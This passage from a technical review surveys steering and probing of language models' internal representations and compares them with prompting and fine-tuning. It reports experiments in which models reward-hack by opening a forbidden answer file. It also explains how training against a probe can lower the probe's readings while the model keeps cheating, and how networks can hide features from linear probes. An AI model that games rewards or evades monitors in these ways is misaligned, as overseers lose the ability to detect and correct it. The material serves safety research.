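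Taste buds keep correcting the sugar assessor for as long as the animal eats, but the flourishing assessor gets no more corrections once people stop labelling. Fixed rules can also go out of date. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length. The plants they eat grow according to temperature, so as the climate warms, the caribou arrive at the wrong time.

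*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* instead takes human social and moral drives as a possible starting point. Byrnes reasons that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AI systems probably can too. This avoids having to define flourishing, but it requires knowing how the human drives work, and nobody has yet worked that out in enough detail to write them as code.

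### Probe readings as training rewards

Developers of language models can already build a crude version of the design by replacing the assessor with a linear probe and using a line of code to convert the probe's output into a reward or a penalty. Unlike a steering vector, the penalty acts only during training, so the finished model can run without the probe or the code.

An early example is *Features as Rewards*, which used probe readings as rewards to reduce hallucinations. It came from Goodfire, a company that rents its interpretability tools to other AI developers. In November 2026, Goodfire researchers published a much broader set of experiments, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). *Shaping & Monitoring* distinguishes penalising a model for expressing a concept from penalising it for relying on that concept. For instance,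 a model that refuses harmful requests has to rely on recognising harm, but should not express harm in its answers.

Their test of reward hacking gave Qwen3.5-9B arithmetic puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only an interval containing the target. The target itself was in a file that the model was told not to open. The model also had a permitted shortcut, because the target was always the lowest number in the interval.

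For each puzzle, training sampled 32 attempts and made the better-rewarded ones more probable. The researchers measured how far the activations at layer 19 lay along a direction for cheating, and took the highest reading $M$ in each attempt. They then subtracted a penalty from the ordinary reward $r$:

$$r' = r - \lambda\,\frac{M - \bar{M}}{\sigma_M},$$

where $\bar{M}$ and $\sigma_M$ are the average and standard deviation of the readings in the group, and $\lambda$ is at most 0.4. Suppose two attempts both earn a reward of 1. One opens the file and has a reading 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the other has a reading 0.5 below. At full strength, their rewards become 0.4 and 1.2. The researchers reduced $\lambda$ when the rewards in a group were similar, and it fell to zero when they were identical. The penalty therefore has to take hold before every attempt cheats successfully.

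Without the penalty, the share of attempts that cheated by opening the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. A penalty based on a random direction made no difference. With the real directions, cheating nearly disappeared within about ten updates, and the model solved 96–98% of the puzzles without opening the file. Simply discarding the attempts that cheated worked in only one of three runs.

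The researchers then tested the models on 512 chess puzzles without further training, again with a forbidden file containing the answer. The original model opened the file in 30% of the puzzles. After ordinary training on arithmetic it did so in 99%, but after training with a penalty, in at most 0.4%. Honest solutions rose from 26% to between 48% and 71%.

These effects are large, but the arithmetic task was favourable because the permitted shortcut could earn as much reward as cheating, so the model lost no reward by leaving the file alone. Opening a file also leaves a record, and the comparison did not include a penalty based on that record. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a different task in which a probe detected cheating almost perfectly but added almost nothing to a simple check of the output. Probes should be more useful for cheating that leaves no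 such trace.

Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its refusals removed. For harmful requests, the reward consisted only of the probe reading and a term that kept the model close to a reference model. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the harmfulness score fell from about 0.7 to 0.01 for both models. The models also became more cautious. On a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, Mistral went from answering 98% to answering 80%, the minimum the researchers allowed when choosing which version of the model to report. They did only one training run for each setting.

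### Penalising reliance on sycophancy

Fel and colleagues applied the other kind of penalty to sycophancy. They studied a training stage that taught OLMo 3, an openly released model, to favour the better of two replies but also made it more sycophantic. A judge model found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples, and removing 30,000 suspicious pairs barely helped.

The penalty instead measures how much the model's preference between two replies depends on sycophancy. If $s$ is the strength of the preference, $z$ the activation and $v$ the sycophancy direction, the most successful version is

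$$\left[(\nabla s \cdot v)(z \cdot v)\right]^2.$$

Suppose the preference is $s = 2z_1 + z_2$, the sycophancy direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (3, 1). The preference changes by 2 for each unit of sycophancy, and the activation contains 3 units, so the penalty is (2 × 3)² = 36. Training can lower the penalty by reducing the 2, so that the preference depends less on sycophancy, or by reducing the 3, so that the network represents less of it.

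On models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, the penalty kept sycophancy near its earlier level and preserved the gains on general benchmarks. Sycophancy here meant how often a model changed its answer to a factual question after the user called the answer wrong. As described, this measure also counts cases where the first answer was wrong, so a lower rate could partly reflect models rejecting valid corrections. The sycophancy specification would need a separate test for those cases.

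### Why a lower reading may mean little

Training against a probe can go wrong because the model can lower the probe's reading either by producing less of the behaviour or by representing the same behaviour differently. Suppose a probe measures the first coordinate, and cheating produces the activation (3, 0). If training changes this activation to (0, 3), and the later layers adjust to use the second coordinate, the reading falls to zero while the model continues to cheat.

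For a text $y$ that the model writes with probability $\pi(y)$, and a probe reading $q$, the gradient of the average reading has a term for each route:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[q] = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla q\right].$$

The term with $\log \pi(y)$ changes which texts the model writes. The term with $\nabla q$ changes the reading for a given text, and a developer can leave it out by treating the reading as a constant. Fel and colleagues trained models with and without this direct term. They ran each trained model on the same existing texts, so that any change in the probe's accuracy came from the model's representations rather than new behaviour.

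| Experiment | Original probe before training | Original probe, direct term included | Original probe, direct term left out | New probe fitted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful requests (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, and AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful answer above a random safe one. Chance is 0.5 for both. Including the direct term made the original probe nearly useless, but a new probe could still recover the information.

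In the arithmetic experiment, the behaviour improved even when the original probe stopped working. The feared failure was clearer with harmful requests. When the researchers trained through a fixed probe, its accuracy collapsed, but the harmfulness score fell only from about 0.7 to 0.53–0.62. Refitting the probe after every update lowered the score to 0.05–0.07, but the models then answered only 36–52% of the safe prompts.

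If the readings come from a frozen copy of the original model, training cannot alter them directly, but it can still change the text that the copy reads. In longer runs with a frozen copy, the original probe kept working and the harmfulness score stayed at 0.01, but the answers to harmful requests turned into long moralising speeches or strings of refusals. The two models answered only 40% and 58% of the safe prompts. An accurate probe does not prevent such failures either. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found a probe that identified correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly in a 0.5-billion-parameter model. When they added it to the reward, performance collapsed.

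Regular refitting resembles Byrnes's scheme, in which the steering subsystem keeps correcting the assessors, but refitting too often can lead the network to store a feature in a form that a linear probe misses. Fel and colleagues studied a small artificial network from which they repeatedly removed an unwanted feature. When they searched for the feature again at intervals of 20 steps or more, the network rebuilt it along a new direction that a linear probe could read. At intervals of 10 steps or fewer, the network stored it in combination with other features, though a non-linear probe could still read it almost perfectly. For example, if the unwanted feature $x$ and a useful feature $c$ are each 1 or −1, the network can store the product $xc$. On average this product is the same for both values of $x$, so a linear probe cannot detect $x$, but a later layer can recover it by multiplying by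 $c$ again.

Every refit also needs new labels, which are easy to collect for whether a file was opened but hard to collect for a concept such as flourishing. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the models in these experiments were roughly 1/300th the size of the leading systems. Fel expects larger models to have cleaner representations, which would make probes easier to build, but his paper does not establish whether the concepts would stay as readable after training at that scale.

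## Whether internal signals do better than prompts and fine-tuning

Every method so far requires access to the model's activations or its training, a set of examples, and usually a search for the right layer and dose. A sceptic will ask why the developer doesn't just write an instruction, which for the sycophancy signal could be "If the user's claim is false, say so. If it is true, agree." This takes a minute to write and also works on closed commercial models. The developer doesn't need to specify an address inside the network, because training has already taught the model to turn instructions into whatever internal changes they require. The instruction also explicitly distinguishes true claims from false ones, which Buchan's vector failed to do.

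If the model ignores the instruction, the sceptic can instead propose light fine-tuning, for example with LoRA, on the same examples the developer would have used to find a steering vector.

A steering vector might have a large effect, depend on the right direction and represent the right concept, and still be the wrong tool if an instruction achieves more of the target behaviour with less damage. Using internal signals would then need some other justification.

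### How AxBench scores concept control

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well prompting, fine-tuning and internal signals work a given concept into a model's answers to ordinary requests. The comparison used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer drawn from the machine-written labels of SAE features. For each concept, the methods that needed training data got 72 texts containing it and 72 ordinary answers. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and this was placed before the request.

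A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($C$), how relevant it is to the request ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

or 0 if any of the three is 0. Two examples come from Jørgensen and Hansen, who ran the same test. When they amplified an "alcohol" feature and asked for the French for "good evening", the model correctly answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, so the overall score was 1.5. With a "China" feature amplified, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing. That answer got 2 for the concept but 0 for relevance, and therefore 0 overall.

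Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths of each steering method on ten requests per concept. They picked the best strength on five of the requests and reported the score on the other five. The table gives the average over the two layers in each model.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Representation finetuning (LoReFT) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not tested |
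| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Rank-1 trained intervention (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting scored highest, averaging 0.894 over all four layers. Its score rose steeply with model size, while most other methods' scores barely changed. The SAE features averaged 0.165, well below even the difference in means.

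Wu and colleagues rank fine-tuning second, but this depends on their counting representation finetuning as a fine-tuning baseline. Representation finetuning edits activations, so in the terms used here it is an internal signal. It beat LoRA on the larger model. The ranking therefore supports the sceptic's case about prompts much more than the case about fine-tuning.

Internal methods were much better at detecting concepts than at steering the model to produce them. The difference in means detected concepts with an AUROC of 0.942, slightly above the 0.929 of a prompted judge model. The linear probe reached 0.940 but was nearly useless for steering. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept raised their AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score. So a developer might reasonably use an internal reading to decide when to intervene and a prompt to carry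 out the intervention.

Wu and colleagues admit that the SAE scores partly reflect poor labels, because automatic labelling favours individual words over abstract concepts.

### What supervision added to the SAE features

Jørgensen and Hansen addressed this weakness in their May 2026 reply. They took the 50 best matches between features and tags from each of 11 Stack Exchange forums and used the matched features to steer two layers of Gemma-2-9B. With the tags from several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but they still scored below prompting. The researchers had tuned their procedure on only one layer and seven forums, so the results for the other layer were a fair test.

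They also clamped the features instead of adding them, and tuned the dose on more answers per feature. Neither change explains the improvement, because the scores for 100 random features with the old machine-written labels were largely consistent with AxBench's.

The features that supervision selected steered better than random ones, even when both sets kept their old labels. It is harder to tell how much the new labels added, because they also made the task easier. Prompting improved with them too, possibly because a model understands a label like "baseball" more easily than a machine-written description.

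This weakens the comparison with LoRA. The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, and LoRA might well have improved on the simpler tags, as prompting did. LoRA was also the weakest of the three fine-tuning baselines. The procedure starts from the features and keeps whichever concepts match them, but a developer starts from a concept and may find that no feature matches it. With Llama-3.1-8B and a different set of SAEs, Jørgensen and Hansen did not manage to steer well.

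The selected features scored nearly as high as prompting for including the concept, so most of the remaining gap was in relevance and fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful for research than in products. However, the judge may have scored steering a little too low. It gave 0 for the concept when a "spain" feature made the model write its code comment in Spanish.

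### Copying what a prompt does

If prompts work well, a developer could try to reproduce their effect inside the network. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran a model on the same answer with and without an instruction in front of it, and calculated the difference in activations at each token. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas a standard steering vector changes them by the same amount at every token.

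Their method therefore sets the dose separately for each token:

$$h' = h + \alpha \max(0,\ w \cdot h + b)\,z,$$

where $z$ is the steering direction, $\alpha$ the overall strength, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. Suppose $w$ is (0.5, 0), $b$ is −1 and $\alpha$ is 1. The activation (1, 2) gives −0.5, so the method leaves it alone, while (6, 2) gives 2 and gets a push of twice $z$. In the best version, training adjusts the method at every layer until the activations match those that the instruction produces.

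This version, A-PSR, beat prompting on AxBench, scoring 0.87 against 0.73 on the 2B model and 1.12 against 1.08 on the 9B model. Heyman and Vandeputte also steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, setting the steering strength so that the answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average trait score was 83.9 out of 100 for steering, against 71.6 for prompting. On the two Llama models, steering led by a point or less. The usual difference-in-means method scored only about 30 to 35 at the same level of coherence.

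Prompting did better on instructions about format. A variant of A-PSR trained on the wording of the answers beat prompting on one of four models and lost to it by 14 percentage points on Gemma-2-9B. Some of these instructions contain a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single direction cannot convey.

One internal signal now beats prompting on AxBench, but it is trained to copy a prompt's effects, so a developer first needs a prompt that works.

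### Counting the side effects

AxBench measures only two kinds of damage, to relevance and to fluency. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, present a much broader evaluation called SteerScope, with 15 measures. One is how well the answers include the concept, scored from 0 to 2 as in AxBench. Eleven cover side effects:

- fluency and relevance
- knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and instruction following
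- truthfulness, and two kinds of social bias
- the success of attempts to bypass the model's refusals, and refusals of harmless requests

The other three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on the training data. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting, LoRA, and full fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models.

For side effects, they compare the steered model with the unsteered one on each measure, divide the loss by the measure's range, and average the results:

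$$D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_{0,j} - x_j}{s_j},$$

where $x_{0,j}$ is the unsteered score on measure $j$, $x_j$ the steered score and $s_j$ the range. The sign flips for measures such as bias, where lower is better. Suppose relevance falls from 1.90 to 1.46 on its 2-point scale, accuracy in mathematics falls from 60% to 49%, and nothing else changes. The two losses are 0.22 and 0.11, so $D$ is 0.03. A small average can therefore hide a loss that would break a specification with a separate limit for each protected property.

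Yang and colleagues ran each adjustable method at a range of doses and plotted $D$ against the concept score. Each of these methods gives a curve, while prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning are single points. Higher concept scores generally came with more side effects. On both models, no activation method had a higher concept score than prompting without also having a higher $D$. At its best overall dose, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with a $D$ of 0.11 and 0.12 respectively.

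Equal weights are an arbitrary choice, so the researchers also drew a million random sets of weights. When all weightings were equally likely, some method beat prompting on both axes in less than 0.2% of draws. When the draws favoured weightings that concentrate on a few measures, the share rose to 11% on the smaller model and 8% on the larger one. A developer who cares about only one or two properties could therefore find a method that works better than prompting.

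A-PSR includes more of the concept than prompting does but also does more damage, so neither method is better on both measures. This trade-off appears in the results for English requests on 50 text concepts, which are measured as changes from the unsteered model on the 2-point scales.

| Method | 2B: gain in concept | 2B: loss of relevance | 9B: gain in concept | 9B: loss of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
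| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| One fixed sentence naming the concept | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.45 | 0.51 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Representation finetuning | 1.21 | 0.42 | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

LoRA reduced relevance more than the written prompts did on both models. On the larger model, A-PSR produced much more of the concept than LoRA with about the same loss of relevance. Full fine-tuning, tested on only a few concepts because of limited resources, reduced relevance more than any other method in the table. These results give little support to the claim that light fine-tuning has more effect with less damage.

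Prompting also had a built-in advantage on five of the eleven side-effect measures, where the model only chooses between listed answers. An instruction to mention baseball may have little effect on that choice, but an added vector still changes the activations. None of the 23 methods had a separate trigger to switch it off on such questions, so SteerScope is a fair test only of signals that are always on.

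The scores are a weaker point because single ratings are noisy, whether they come from the judge or a person. In the original AxBench study, the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with those of five people. The people agreed with each other no better (0.57), so the judge is about as good as a person.

Prompts also need no training examples, while A-PSR needs enough of them to outperform prompting. With only 24 labelled examples per concept, A-PSR improved the overall AxBench-style score by 0.63 on the smaller model and 0.91 on the larger one, less than the improvements of 0.79 and 1.06 from written prompts.

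### What the defenders can show

Defenders of internal signals point out that a developer can adjust a coefficient gradually, and the curves in SteerScope confirm this for steering. But the claim that prompts can't do something similar is only an argument. The fixed sentence in the table told the model to use the concept even where it made no sense, and on the larger model this produced a third more of the concept than the written prompts did. Neither benchmark tests a graded series of instructions, from "mention it if relevant" to "mention it in every sentence".

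Yang and colleagues argue that steering is still useful mainly because it can produce very strong effects. In their tests on the smaller model, A-PSR had a much stronger effect than either kind of prompt. On the larger model, the fixed sentence had a slightly stronger effect than A-PSR but lost two and a half times as much relevance. The internal signal looks like the better choice for a developer who needs a strong effect and can tolerate some damage.

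A steering vector also takes up no room in the model's context, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. A 200-token instruction would fill 2.5% of an 8,000-token context, so the saving is small unless the instructions are long. Neither AxBench nor SteerScope measures how this saving affects speed, memory or quality.

The most interesting reply concerns models that do not follow the instruction. Here the evidence is mixed in kind:

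- *Attacks on the prompt.* A user can write text that overrides a developer's instruction. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) reports that trained signals for suppressing a concept in the larger Gemma 3 models withstood attacks that broke prompt-based defences. Castillo and colleagues found something similar for MANCELLE's built-in concepts.
- *Instructions the model follows only some of the time.* Heyman and Vandeputte combined a format instruction with a trained signal. Compliance on Mistral-7B rose from 61.8% to 85.5%, although coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5. On Gemma-2-9B, it rose from 85.7% to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence.
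- *Behaviour that training has made resistant to requests.* Removing the refusal direction shows that an internal signal can override training, but it is not a comparison with the best available prompt.
- *Models with no training in following instructions.* The case for internal signals should be strongest here, but it remains an argument as far as these benchmarks go, because both used instruction-tuned models throughout.

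The second result also makes comparing prompts against vectors look somewhat artificial, since a developer can use both together. It may be more useful to measure what a vector adds to a good prompt.

### A comparison that would settle it

The decisive test would compare methods at equal damage. Suppose a prompt raises the target score by 0.96 with a $D$ of 0.08. A steering method raises it by 0.80 with a $D$ of 0.05 at one dose, and by 1.20 with a $D$ of 0.11 at the next. A $D$ of 0.08 is halfway between the two, so at that level steering should raise the score by about 1.00, slightly more than the prompt does. Heyman and Vandeputte already match methods this way, but only on coherence.

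The test would also need to try prompts at several strengths, and to choose each method's dose on one set of questions before testing it on another. SteerScope chose each dose on the same full set of questions it used for its main results. The test should allow a trigger that determines when an internal signal is applied, and one arm should combine a signal with a prompt.

The targets should include behaviours that a developer would want to control. Mentioning baseball in an answer about something else is a convenient test because a judge can easily spot it. The sycophancy specification is harder because the right answer depends on whether the user's claim is true. An instruction can state that condition, and it would be useful to know how much stating it contributes to the result.

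Eleven side effects may still be too few to match on. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models, and found widespread side effects. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the effect, so a developer can't safely use it to shorten the list of side effects to check. Taking the same measurements for prompts and LoRA would show whether their side effects are narrower.

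Model size could matter most. AxBench and SteerScope test models only up to 9 billion parameters. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* reports that its training method beat two earlier ones at four sizes of Gemma and significantly narrowed the gap with prompting, but did not close it. A-PSR beat prompting on AxBench, but its lead shrank from 0.14 on the 2B model to 0.045 on the 9B model, and two models are too few to establish a trend. If the lead disappears in much larger models at equal damage, an instruction will be the better default, and internal signals will need to prove useful where instructions fail.

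## Whether the effect depends on the chosen direction

Even if a steering vector outperforms a good prompt at equal damage to the model, its direction might not be the reason. Adding any large vector disturbs the model, which may make it agree with users less often regardless of what the vector represents. To rule this out, a developer can run the same test with comparison directions that lack the intended meaning.

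*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that steered the language model OLMo towards and away from social events in stories. At one strength, steering towards social events raised their rate about 17 percentage points above the unsteered model's, and steering away lowered it 24 points below. But steering in a random direction also lowered the rate, by 6.6 points. Measured against the random direction, the effects were +23.7 and −17.8 points. Steering away had looked stronger only because disturbing the model itself lowered the rate. The experiment used a single random direction, which might have been unusual.

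Almost any direction can steer a model if its strength is flexible enough. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, steering Qwen2.5-7B at a fixed strength gave an average accuracy of 32% on 11 tasks with random directions and 65% with RFM directions. When the strength was learned separately for each input and layer, random directions reached 72%, more than RFM directions at a fixed strength. The learned strengths must have supplied much of the information about the task. A comparison is therefore fair only if the comparison directions get the same tuning as the direction being tested.

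### Random, subspace and sign-reversed directions

The weakest test compares the steering vector with a random direction, made by drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution and rescaling the result to the steering vector's length. In 5,000 dimensions, the cosine between the two is typically about 1/√5000, or 0.014. If the steering vector has a larger effect than random directions do, most vectors of the same length would not produce that effect.

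Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and later layers may respond more to the directions with more variation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared random directions with differences between pairs of artificial activations, generated to have the same average and correlations as real ones. These differences changed the next-token probabilities more than random directions of the same length. A steering vector is also a difference between activations, so it might have a larger effect than a random direction just because it resembles a difference between real activations.

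A stronger comparison uses random directions from the main subspace of the activations, which is spanned by the few directions along which they vary most. Non-random directions can also be used for comparison, and they sometimes change the conclusion. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the vector for the intended task had a larger effect on a Qwen model (0.544) than a random direction did (0.175), but a smaller effect than three structured comparison directions (0.612 to 0.665).

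In the strongest of the usual comparisons, the developer rebuilds the vector from the same contrast pairs after tossing a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two replies. The pairs in the earlier example had differences of (5, 2) and (3, 4), which averaged to the steering vector (4, 3). Swapping the replies in the second pair reverses the sign of its difference, so the average becomes (1, −1), whose cosine with the original vector is only 0.14. Sign reversal keeps the texts, the recording position and the averaging the same, but breaks the consistent link between the labels and the differences. If the procedure would produce the effect from any texts of this kind, the sign-reversed vectors should produce it too.

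Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models a multiple-choice question with a hint naming a wrong answer, then tested whether the computation behind the model's later explanation still depended on the hint. In one model, a direction fitted to the hint had a clearly larger effect than a random direction matched to the spread of real activations. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of that effect, so most of it came from the fitting procedure. Comparing against the random direction alone would not have revealed this.

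### Equal length and equal KL

Researchers usually give the comparison direction the same length as the steering vector. Equal length does not mean equal disturbance, because the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, an audit method published in August 2026, match the KL divergence instead. For a small dose $c$ along a direction $v$, they use the approximation

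$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\,v^{\top} F v,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to small changes in the activation. The number $v^{\top} F v$ is the direction's Fisher value. (They weight the logarithms in the KL divergence by the unsteered probabilities, which makes almost no difference for small changes.)

Suppose two directions of length 1 have Fisher values of 1 and 9. Per unit of dose, the first raises the score for disagreement by 3 and the second by 6.

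| | Fisher value 1 | Fisher value 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length: dose | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Equal length: KL divergence | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Equal length: change in score | 1.34 | 2.68 |
| Equal KL: dose | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Equal KL: KL divergence | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Equal KL: change in score | 1.34 | 0.89 |

At equal length, the direction with the Fisher value of 9 looks twice as effective, but it disturbs the output nine times as much. At equal KL, the other direction has the larger effect. (A KL divergence of 0.90 is probably too large for the approximation to be accurate, but the ranking shows the problem.)

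Luo and colleagues adjust each direction's dose until the KL divergence over 16 tokens, measured on prompts unrelated to the behaviour, is between 0.09 and 0.11. They do this without looking at the behaviour score. This matches the directions only on those prompts, so two directions with equal KL there may still disturb the model's answers to the test questions by different amounts.

Interventions that remove a component need a separate check because their dose cannot be adjusted. Removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (6, 2) changes it by 6 units, while removing (0, 1) changes it by only 2, although both directions have length 1. Eftekharizadeh therefore recorded the size of every edit. One model passed the label-scrambling test on one measure, but the real and comparison edits differed in size, so the cause of that result is uncertain.

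### SteerCheck on a sycophancy vector

Luo and colleagues tested a difference-in-means vector meant to reduce sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They scored each of 128 questions by the model's logit for the intended answer minus its logit for the other answer, which equals the log odds between the two. The vector raised this score by 4.23 on average, multiplying the odds of the intended answer by roughly 69. They then tested 320 directions of each kind at the same KL divergence, drawing the subspace directions from the eight main directions of variation.

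| Comparison directions | 95th percentile of their effects | Draws with an effect of at least 4.23 | Adjusted p-value | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0% |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 7.8% |
| Sign-reversed | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 25.3% |

At a threshold of 0.01, the vector's mean effect passed the comparisons with random and subspace directions but failed the comparison with sign-reversed ones. Random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the vector's effect. A developer who compared the steered model only with the unsteered one would have attributed that quarter to the vector's direction. The rest depends on direction, since the same vector with its sign flipped lowered the score by 3.90.

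The failure against the sign-reversed directions is harder to interpret because the four draws that beat the vector pointed in nearly the same direction as it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

To see why random signs so often produce a vector close to the original, suppose there are 100 pairs. Each pair's difference has 3 units along a shared direction and 4 units along a direction of its own, at right angles to all the others, so its length is 5. If 54 signs stay positive and 46 flip, the average keeps (54 − 46)/100 × 3 = 0.24 units along the shared direction. Because the separate parts are at right angles, their average has a length of 4/√100 = 0.4 whatever their signs. The cosine with the original vector is then just over 0.5. With random signs, at least 54 of the 100 stay positive about 24% of the time.

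The sign-reversed average is much shorter than the original, but the audit scales it back up to the same KL divergence, which restores its strength. Using more pairs doesn't help, because both parts of the average shrink at the same rate. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosines is approximately

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(d_i \cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\lVert d_i \rVert)},$$

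where $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$, $u$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and rms is the square root of the average square. In the example, $A$ is 3/5, or 0.6. For the Qwen3-14B vector, it was 0.606 and the measured standard deviation was 0.577. In 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, between 15% and 48% of simulated draws had a cosine of at least 0.5.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the pairs' differences point the same way, but $A$ also grows as they agree more. If every pair had exactly the same difference, every sign-reversed vector would, after rescaling, be either the original or its exact opposite, except in the rare draw where the signs cancel completely. About half of them would match the original's effect, so even the best possible steering vector would fail the test. Failing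 against independently reversed pairs is therefore weak evidence against a vector, although passing is informative.

### Many directions can have the same effect

The 960 comparison directions also show how the effect grows with similarity to the steering vector. Luo and colleagues grouped them by cosine.

| Average cosine with the vector | Average effect, as a share of the vector's effect |
|---|---|
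| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Directions that share fairly little with the vector achieve most of its effect. The groups mix all three kinds of direction, which also differ in other ways, and the result covers only one behaviour at one layer of one model. Even so, the curve is almost flat where it would be steep if the effect depended on one particular direction.

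Mathematically, too, behaviour cannot single out one direction, because different vectors can have the same effect. Suppose the next layer computes 2 × the first coordinate + 1 × the second. Adding (1, 0) raises the result by 2. Adding (1, −2) changes nothing, because 2 − 2 = 0, so adding (1, 0) + (1, −2) = (2, −2) also raises the result by 2. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves that, for small doses, infinitely many steering vectors produce identical behaviour whenever some directions have no effect on the output.

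Their experiments are less convincing than the proof. They added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits and found negligible differences in the outputs. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods and reported equivalent effects, even for two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54. Vectors with such different directions should not both make text more positive, so perhaps neither did much at the tested dose. Comparing the steered outputs only with each other cannot rule this out.

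### Two positive controls

Failing the audit would mean little if no vector could pass it, so Luo and colleagues tested vectors for continuing an English text in French, which they expected to work, and, as a harder case, vectors for making text less toxic. They used 512 questions and 999 comparison directions of each of three kinds. To pass, a vector had to beat all three kinds on both its average effect and its "weak tail", the effect near the bottom 5% of questions.

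| Model | Behaviour | Average effect | Weak-tail effect | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | French | 12.5 | 7.17 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | French | 1.23 | 0.534 | Yes |
| Qwen3-14B | Less toxic | 1.12 | −0.285 | No |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Less toxic | 2.65 | 0.611 | Yes |

Vectors in two different model families can pass, but their test differed slightly from the one the sycophancy vector failed. The researchers balanced the signs, keeping eight pairs and reversing eight in every block of 16. In the example with 100 pairs, an exact balance leaves nothing along the shared direction, so the sign-reversed vectors would no longer resemble the original. Balancing probably makes the test easier to pass, and arguably also better. Because of this change, the French results don't show that a good vector could have passed the unbalanced version. None of the vectors that passed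 did so again in a sensitivity check that let the signs depart slightly from the assumed randomness.

### Why Raj's comparison directions had almost no effect

In November 2026, Raj ran a much broader test on 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and dose, which had already been fixed under limits on capability loss. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average. The average increase was less than 0.004 for each of the three kinds of comparison direction, which were random directions of equal length, sign-reversed directions of equal length, and random directions matched by KL divergence.

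Differences in design explain most of why this result looks much cleaner than SteerCheck's. The average effect of sign-reversed vectors should be near zero however closely they resemble the original, because a draw with a cosine of 0.9 is as likely as one with a cosine of −0.9, and their effects roughly cancel. SteerCheck's verdict depends on how many individual draws match the real vector, which cannot be determined from an average.

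Raj's settings also include steering both towards and away from each behaviour. If a disturbance makes a model disagree more whatever its direction, it counts as a gain when the aim is disagreement and a loss when the aim is agreement. Averaging over both would hide a general shift like the one Luo's team found with random directions, which they could see because they measured one behaviour in one direction.

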